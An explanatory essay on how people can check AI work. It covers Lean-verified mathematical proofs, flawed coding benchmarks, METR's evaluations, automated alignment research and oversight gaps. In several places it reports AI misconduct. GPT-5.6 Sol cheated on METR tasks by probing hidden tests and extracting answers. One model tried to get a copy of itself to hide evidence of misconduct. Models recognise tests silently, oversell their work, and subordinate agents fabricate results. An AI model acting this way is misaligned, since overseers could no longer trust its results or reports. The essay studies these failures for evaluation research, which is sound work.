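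Finally, the system has to behave in tests as it does in real use. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on Anthropic's report about that model, points out that models can often recognise a test without saying so, which is partly why researchers doubt how reliable alignment assessments are. In September 2026, OpenAI also said that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its leading model, had become harder to monitor.

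Researchers can test part of this by widening the gap between the evaluator and the system while keeping the correct answers to themselves. If the system stayed equally honest as the gap grew, researchers would have more reason to expect the same when people are the evaluators. If honesty declined, the rate of decline would give developers some idea of how far to trust the method. Hubinger expects the best evidence about future training methods to come from similar tests, in which researchers deliberately build models with known faults and check whether a method removes them.

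## Machine-written mathematics, with and without formal proof

The honesty experiments depended on answers that somebody already knew, but in mathematics a computer can check a sufficiently detailed proof even if nobody knew beforehand whether the theorem was true, and even if nobody can follow the argument. A weak evaluator can therefore sometimes check a much stronger system's work almost completely.

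### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and their proofs. A theorem is a precise formula, and its proof is code that derives it from definitions, axioms (basic assumptions) and earlier theorems. A small program called the kernel checks the proof and accepts a step only if it follows by one of a fixed set of rules.

An example is the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even, where "n is even" means that n = 2k for some whole number k. The proof adds two even numbers, 2k and 2m, to get 2k + 2m, and rewrites the sum as 2(k + m). The kernel confirms that a known rule of arithmetic allows this rewriting and that the result fits the definition. If the author had written 2(k × m) instead, no rule would allow the step, and the kernel would reject the proof.

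The kernel's false-pass rate stays close to zero however capable the author is. A stronger system can find proofs that a weaker one can't, but it can't get an invalid step past the kernel. Making the proof longer doesn't help either, because the kernel checks every step the same way, whereas a human referee gets tired over hundreds of pages.

The rate is not quite zero, because a kernel can contain bugs, and an optimiser might find one. Lean also lets authors add their own axioms or write "sorry" in place of a missing step, so people have to check for both. When OpenAI published ten mathematical results in August 2026, Quartz (2026) reported that their Lean proofs contained no "sorry".

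### A proof of 17 million lines

The most demanding test so far came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers, was perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The proof is a Lean library of 17 million lines, which would take about 590 days to read at one line a second for eight hours a day.

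The maintainers of Lean and Mathlib, a large shared library of formalised mathematics, certified the proof within a day. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they used several independent checkers, so a bug in one would probably not have let a false proof through. Two of the checkers have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. The maintainers also ran the checkers on an inert copy, in case the original files contained malicious code. These are sensible precautions against an author that might search for the evaluator's mistakes.

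Nobody had to understand the argument. Alpöge said he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics around it, and *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reports the Oxford mathematician James Maynard as saying that no human fully understands it yet. In early December, the Clay Mathematics Institute was still deciding whether to award its $1 million prize for a solution.

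### The 722 manuscripts

Most machine-written mathematics is harder to assess because only some of it has a formal proof. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results had formal proofs in Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). If each family has one main result, about 156 results had a formal proof and 216 did not. OpenAI warned that some of the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

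A day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases repairing proofs or correcting claims. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with detecting the error behind the withdrawals. The 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the release, but the share with errors is probably higher, since few people could have read much of it in a day.

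Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the proofs without Lean verification. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory, his own field. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he found seven relevant and only one formally verified.

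One of the best-known results is a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a major problem in geometry. In late November it was still unchecked, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said the result had simplified his work, but that he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof. If the proof turned out to be wrong, anything that relies on it would have to be reconsidered, as happened with the two manuscripts that depended on the sign error.

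Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks OpenAI should have announced the formally verified manuscripts first. This would have kept unchecked errors out of the first announcement, but it would also have delayed more than half of the main results, most of which may be correct. Any evaluator that rejects outputs it can't check faces the same trade-off.

Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. This matters because the number of wrong proofs that pass review depends on how many the model writes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model solves 300 of 4,000 problems and writes a wrong proof for each of the other 3,700. A reviewer who accepts every correct proof and 1% of the wrong ones would accept 337 proofs, of which 37, or 11%, are wrong. With Lean, the number of failures hardly matters because practically none of the wrong proofs would pass.

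### When the paper and the code differ

A month earlier, OpenAI had published a more famous result about the equations of fluid motion. The company's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof, both written and in Lean, that a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with its speed becoming infinite in a finite time. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and formalising it took another 17 hours.

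Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was technically correct but had learned little from its 166 pages. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, then compared the paper with the Lean code and found that some statements and arguments differed.

One difference concerns an operation that turns an input function into an output function. The paper claims that bounds on the input's derivatives up to order m + 4 limit the output's derivatives up to order m. The closest Lean theorem is weaker because it requires bounds up to order m + 5. When m is 2, for example, the paper's claim covers a function with known bounds on only its first six derivatives, but the Lean theorem also requires a bound on the seventh.

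Both proofs break the function into waves of different frequencies and add up their contributions. The paper uses four extra derivatives, which makes the contributions shrink with at least the third power of the frequency. The Lean code uses five and gets the fourth power. Both rates keep the total finite, because in two dimensions any power above the second is enough. Lean has not checked the paper's bound, but Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that it is false.

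They also give a much simpler example. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a bad proof of this true statement, using the incorrect factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to translate the argument into Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof of the theorem even though the written argument was wrong.

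This is a natural result of how an AI system translates proofs. It revises the code until Lean accepts it, and Lean checks only whether the code proves the formal theorem, not whether it follows the written argument. If that argument is wrong, the system can get its code accepted only by finding a different one.

Hansen still thinks the Lean code solves the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The theorem therefore looks sound, but the written proof still needs ordinary peer review. Formal acceptance by the Clay Institute will take longer because its rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

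### Proving less than the description claims

A mismatch in the theorem itself is more serious than one in the proof. Suppose somebody asks a system to prove Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The system returns a Lean proof of this statement:

For every even n > 2, there are whole numbers p and q with p + q = n such that, if p is prime, then q is prime.

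It looks similar, but it replaces "p is prime and q is prime" with "if p is prime, then q is prime". The new statement is easy to prove by choosing p = 0 and q = n. Since 0 is not prime, the "if" condition is not met, so the statement counts as true. The kernel would correctly accept this proof, but anyone who called it a proof of Goldbach's conjecture would be making a false claim.

Definitions can cause similar trouble. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A theorem stated with these numbers, saying that a company's income minus its costs is never below zero, would therefore be true even for a company that loses money.

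Even a correct formal statement may be narrower than its popular description. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result includes a smooth external force on the fluid, which the Clay Institute's formulation of the problem allows. A reader told only that "fluids can break down" might think the result covered a fluid with no external force.

People can reduce these risks by writing the formal statement themselves before the system starts work. If the system writes both the statement and the proof, it can prove an easier theorem than the one intended, and the kernel will still accept the proof. For the Riemann hypothesis, two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the statement in Mathlib. People still had to trust that statement and its definitions, but these are tiny compared with the 17 million lines of proof.

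The job is harder for hundreds of specialised results, each with its own statement and perhaps its own definitions. Bastounis and colleagues argue that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is, in general, even harder than determining whether a program will stop. This claim is about the worst case, so it doesn't rule out reliable statements of most famous problems, because mathematicians agree on what those problems mean.

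### Correct results that people cannot use

Lean does not check whether a result is new, important or helpful. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, told NPR that the Navier–Stokes paper "is not written for humans" and would need serious rewriting before it could help the field. The theorem may be true, but mathematicians had hoped that solving the problem would also give them new tools for understanding fluids.

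Lean also does not check whether a paper gives other researchers proper credit. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports complaints about the academic rigour of OpenAI's ten August results, all of which had passed Lean's check. A system that has found several valid proofs can also choose which to present, and Lean does not check which is clearest.

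Formal checking also requires access to the proof. In late October, OpenAI said its model had proved part of another Clay problem, the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. The company withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee said it wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it. Until then, other mathematicians cannot check the claim.

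### Mistakes in experts' answers

Many mathematics benchmarks avoid proofs and compare a system's final answer with an answer key written by experts. This comparison is automatic and takes little effort, but the key can be wrong. Epoch AI, a research organisation, maintains FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems. Its June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of them.

Some errors in a problem make its listed answer wrong, and these penalise the most accurate systems most. Suppose the answer key is wrong on 10 of 100 questions. A system that answers every question correctly scores 90, while a weaker system that makes the same ten mistakes as the key and gets everything else right scores 100. Training on the key would reward systems for repeating its mistakes. This would happen even if the automatic comparison worked perfectly, as it would in a software benchmark with faulty tests.

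Formal proof would prevent many of these errors, because the experts would have to prove their own answers, but it would not catch a question they had formalised incorrectly. When several strong systems disagree with the answer key, that can help people decide which questions to re-examine. The systems might share a mistake, though, so agreement among them doesn't settle which answer is right.

### Beyond mathematics

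The same method works for software when people can state exactly what a program should do. They write the specification, and the author supplies the program and a proof that the program meets it. The two checkers that provably never accept an incorrect proof are examples. Their specification is unusually clear because the rules of logic already define which proofs are incorrect.

Specifications for ordinary programs are easier to leave incomplete. Suppose a developer specifies only that a sorting program must return a list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a system could prove that it does. The developer must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. A payroll system would need a far longer specification, including tax rules that people may interpret differently. A proof that the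 system meets its specification would not cover hardware faults or incorrect data unless the specification did.

Most requests for advice have no formal statement that everyone would accept. If a town asks whether to build a bypass, somebody must first decide how to weigh shorter journeys against noise and lost farmland, and how much traffic to expect. Lean could verify that a recommendation follows from those assumptions. Two groups with different assumptions could each have a correct proof, one for the bypass and one against it.

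Another difficulty with explanations is that their success depends on the reader. A formal proof can establish that every statement in an explanation of a theorem is true, but not that a student will understand the explanation. People can still formalise parts of such requests. A school could ask for a timetable with a proof that no teacher has two classes at once, then judge for itself whether the timetable is good.

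## Software and research work that passes its tests

Few programs are formally proved correct. Developers usually test a program by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the correct ones. These tests are quick and repeatable, but they cover only the cases someone thought to include, and they don't measure whether other programmers can read or maintain the code. Researchers have studied how much passing means by asking whether people could use the work that passed.

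### Test results and maintainers' decisions

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (*Research Update*, 2025). The projects' own developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. The model could not see the developers' tests, and its code passed all of them 38% of the time.

METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the attempts and judged that none was ready to add to the project. Four had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one failed to do its main job. The code was still useful, since METR roughly estimated that fixing a passing attempt would take another 26 minutes, about a third of the time the original developers had needed.

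METR (2026) followed this with a larger comparison using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a project's code and a description of a bug or missing feature, and its changes must pass tests it cannot see. Four maintainers, the developers who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 changes written by five models. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each one.

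The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. To measure that inconsistency, METR had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68%. METR therefore scores models relative to that 68%, so a model whose changes maintainers accept 34% of the time reaches 50% of the human standard.

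METR's figures also allow a rough estimate of how well the tests identify acceptable changes. The five models made 475 attempts at 95 problems and passed the tests on 265, of which maintainers would have accepted about 100. In a small sample of failed attempts, the tests had rejected valid work on only one of 27 problems. By this estimate, about 93% of the changes that maintainers would have accepted passed the tests, as did about 44% of those they would have rejected, so a pass roughly doubled the odds that a change was acceptable. Adjusting for the maintainers' inconsistency raises that multiplier to about 2.5.

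Some of the rejected changes merely had poor style, but others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the original problem. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each model had one attempt, while human developers usually revise their changes after a maintainer comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. METR found weak evidence that test scores were improving faster than acceptance by maintainers, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when it counted only models that led the field at release.

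### Tests that reject correct programs

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having experts review 1,699 problems and keeping 500 that seemed fair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description for 59.4% of the 138.

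In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One problem was to make a diagram tool read type hints, which are notes in Python code about what kind of value a variable holds. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the problem description. A program that solved the problem with a differently named function would fail before the tests checked what it did.

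Another 18.8% had tests for features that the description left out. In one case, the original developer had fixed three faults in a mathematical function at once. The benchmark described only one of them but tested all three, so models often fixed the fault they had been told about and still failed.

These percentages do not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI deliberately examined problems that were difficult for a strong model. It found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of all 500, which is still more than the 5–10% that Epoch AI had estimated. METR's lower rate of wrongly rejected work came from only 27 problems in three projects, and a flawed test does not necessarily reject every correct attempt.

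A model can pass an unfair test if it has already seen the answer. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible. The tests for one problem required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description did not clearly request. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that a particular version of the software had introduced this parameter. All three leading models that OpenAI probed could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. Among such models, a higher score may reflect better memory of the benchmark rather than better programming.

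OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. Some tests reject correct programs, while others check so little that incomplete programs pass. Human reviewers judged inadequate tests to be the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% in a review led by AI agents.

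The best models had reached 80.3% on this benchmark. If 30% of the tasks are broken, solving every sound task would earn only about 70%, so these models must also have passed some broken ones. They could have done this by submitting incomplete programs that the tests failed to catch, or by guessing or remembering requirements that the description omitted, but we can't tell which from the score alone.

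### Three estimates from one set of attempts

Models can also look for ways around the tests. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. This is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. On one task, it hid code in its preliminary submissions to reveal what the tests contained. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

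METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider even the 11.3-hour figure robust. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting the attempt as a success could overstate the model's ability, because finding a hidden answer doesn't show that the model could have produced it. Discarding these attempts avoids both problems, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

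The results were so sensitive partly because there are few long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. Suppose a model solves two of those five honestly and cheats on the other three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure and 100% if it counts as success. The rate is also 100% if the researchers discard the three, since only the two honest attempts remain. METR fits a curve to all its tasks, so the real calculation is less extreme, but a few doubtful attempts can still change the result a lot.

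METR also thinks the wording of its instructions can affect how often a model cheats. It relied on other evidence, including the long-term trend and benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, although METR says this review did not change its conclusions.

METR was somewhat reassured by how visible the cheating was, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. A future model with a cleaner record could be more worrying if it had only learned to hide its misconduct. Outside testers would need much deeper access to OpenAI's systems to tell whether it had.

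### Research questions with no score to improve

Software tests at least produce results quickly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied work that has no automatic test. They took research questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference. One question concerned the personas that language models can adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that analyses tables no longer resembles its earlier data.

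For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to run experiments. It could search the web but could not see the human researchers' paper. Some of those researchers then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. They knew the question well, so they could notice mistakes an ordinary reviewer might miss.

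The agents completed the engineering without human help, except with a fault in the software that ran them. They reviewed earlier research, repaired computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the reviewers rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had begun with reasonable ideas, then abandoned them after small or poorly chosen experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches in its first 14 hours, all of which failed, and then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been looking for could not work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called its argument "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

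The agents also had AI reviewers, which found many of the same faults. One warned that the failure of six hand-designed measures did not show that no better measure existed. The agents mostly responded by qualifying and narrowing their claims instead of changing their experiments, which made the papers more honest but not much more helpful.

The agent's own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues caution that this doesn't show it could recognise good research, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Its false-pass rate looks low in this small sample, but nobody measured how often it would accept a good paper. Another AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that recommendation too much weight.

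Two papers are a very small sample. The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Several leaders of the study were also publicly sceptical that AI would soon improve itself without human help. To check whether the choice of model or software had caused the failures, the researchers repeated one task with GPT-5.6 Sol. It had many of the same problems, though it used more realistic data. It also spent its $3,000 in just over two days, whereas each of the earlier agents had left more than half of its budget unused.

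### Research with benchmarks to improve

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported much better results from the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Working through Anthropic's fellowship programme, they had the model look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Each kind had three to five benchmarks, so the model could try a method, see how it scored and improve it.

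For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score after training − score before training) / (1 − score before training).

A model that rises from 40% to 70% on a benchmark has made half of the possible improvement. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the appropriate root, so a method that achieves 90% of the possible improvement on two benchmarks but none on a third scores zero. This discourages methods that succeed on only some of the tests. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly harmed the model's general abilities.

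The researchers took precautions against the kind of cheating METR had seen. The automated researchers never saw the test examples, a separate program did the scoring, and an AI monitor read their code before each training run. The researchers also kept one benchmark for each behaviour completely hidden. The leading method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks, and the improvements largely persisted in simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when the automated researchers optimised for only one benchmark, the result did not generalise, so testing on an extra benchmark that nobody had optimised against was a real check.

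Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the ten behaviours. The automated researchers found a better method for each one. For deception, Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the human researchers. The comparison favoured the automated researchers, because the people could not see how their ideas performed and then revise them. The automated result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and picking the highest of many noisy scores makes the chosen method look better than it is.

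Comparing this study with Kirgis and colleagues' suggests that agents do much better when they have a score to improve. Both studies used Opus 4.8, so the underlying model cannot explain the difference in results. But the agents worked in different software, and beating an untrained model is a lower standard than writing a paper for a leading conference. A fairer test would give agents the same research question with and without automatic scoring.

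The benchmarks also don't show whether the underlying behaviour has changed. Chen and colleagues give MASK as an example of a public benchmark for deception, but a model can pass it by repeating the same falsehood with and without pressure. The simulated conversations make it less likely that the methods only taught models to pass particular tests, but people still had to decide what counted as deception in those conversations.

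### Work that people can judge only by reflection

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith ranks alignment research by whether people can evaluate it through experiments, formal methods or human reflection. Reflection is the weakest check because people can miss an error in a persuasive argument, and no measurement or proof checker will expose it. Chen and colleagues similarly distinguish the failures they studied from problems such as eliciting latent knowledge, where researchers have no benchmark that settles whether a method works. They cite Bowkis and colleagues, who argue that automated researchers could be dangerous on such problems because people with flawed judgement may miss their errors.

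Many projects need more than one of these checks. An experiment can show that training raised a deception score, but people still have to judge whether the score measures deception. An automated researcher could run the experiment perfectly but argue poorly for the conclusion. The resulting paper might mislead developers about whether a model is safe, even though its numbers are accurate.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, claimed in 2026 that current systems oversell their work on tasks that are hard to check. This would be a serious problem for work that people judge by reflection, because reviewers often start from the author's account of what the work achieved. Evidence from the studies above is mixed. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol cheating, and the incidents OpenAI shared included an attempt to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misconduct.

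Kirgis and colleagues saw less of this. They read the agents' code and work records and found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent experiments. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them. In five cases, a subordinate agent invented or misrepresented a result, but the main agent, instructed to check its subordinates' work, caught the problem each time. Nguyen's criticism still shows that an agent can report its experiments accurately and draw too strong a conclusion from them.

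A system can oversell its work because it intends to mislead or because it misjudges how good the work is. The cause affects how to correct the system, but in either case a reviewer who can't check the work gets a confident report that the evidence does not support.

### Oversight needed and oversight achieved

More human review would help, but companies may not have enough of it. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) define oversight as understanding the development process and exercising informed control over it. The oversight gap is the difference between how much oversight the process needs and how much people achieve. They distinguish both amounts from oversight capacity, which is how much an organisation could achieve with its expertise, staff and tools.

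Suppose 800 AI-written changes a week need careful review. A company has enough reviewers for 500, but under deadline pressure they carefully review only 300, leaving a gap of 500. Hiring more reviewers would not close the gap if they faced the same pressure, because the company already uses only part of its review capacity.

Automation can widen or narrow the gap. AI systems keep detailed records that people can inspect, and they can help with reviewing and free researchers from routine work. But they produce code and experiments faster, perhaps with errors that people find harder to notice. Researchers who no longer do the work themselves may also lose the detailed knowledge they need to review it. Chan and colleagues propose measuring these effects because nobody yet knows which will dominate.

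### Defects that appear after acceptance

One of their proposed measurements is a record of defects in AI-generated work, including when people found them and how carefully the work had been reviewed beforehand. The record lets people check earlier verdicts against later outcomes. For example, a change to a billing program might pass its tests and a reviewer's inspection, then overcharge customers at the end of the month. The customers can recognise the mistake from their bills without understanding the code.

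A company can use such records to judge how well its reviews prevent defects. If defects later appear in 8% of changes that received a quick review and 2% of those that received a thorough one, thorough review may be preventing many defects. To be confident, the company would have to assign the two kinds of review at random, since reviewers normally spend more time on risky changes. It would also have to look for defects equally carefully in both groups.

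The delay in finding defects can itself do harm. Suppose a company accepts 1,000 AI-written changes a week, 5% have a serious defect, and each defect takes ten weeks to appear. After ten weeks, about 500 undiscovered defects are in use at any time. If automation raises output to 5,000 changes a week, the number rises to 2,500, even though the defect rate and the time to find each defect stay the same. To keep it at 500, the company would have to find each defect within two weeks or reduce the defect rate to 1%.

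If a billing program turns out to be faulty, the company can usually repair it and refund its customers. But evidence that arrives late is much less useful when the first failure does permanent harm, or when developers have already built later systems on a faulty result. Chan and colleagues note that defects in scientific papers may come to light only long after publication, and that experts may disagree about whether something is a defect at all.

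In an assessment that followed cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic said its pre-release audits of a model had not led it to expect misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed. The company has since added tests for the behaviours involved, including a security exercise that a model can complete only by going outside the permitted targets. It says the most concerning behaviour is still difficult to identify before release.
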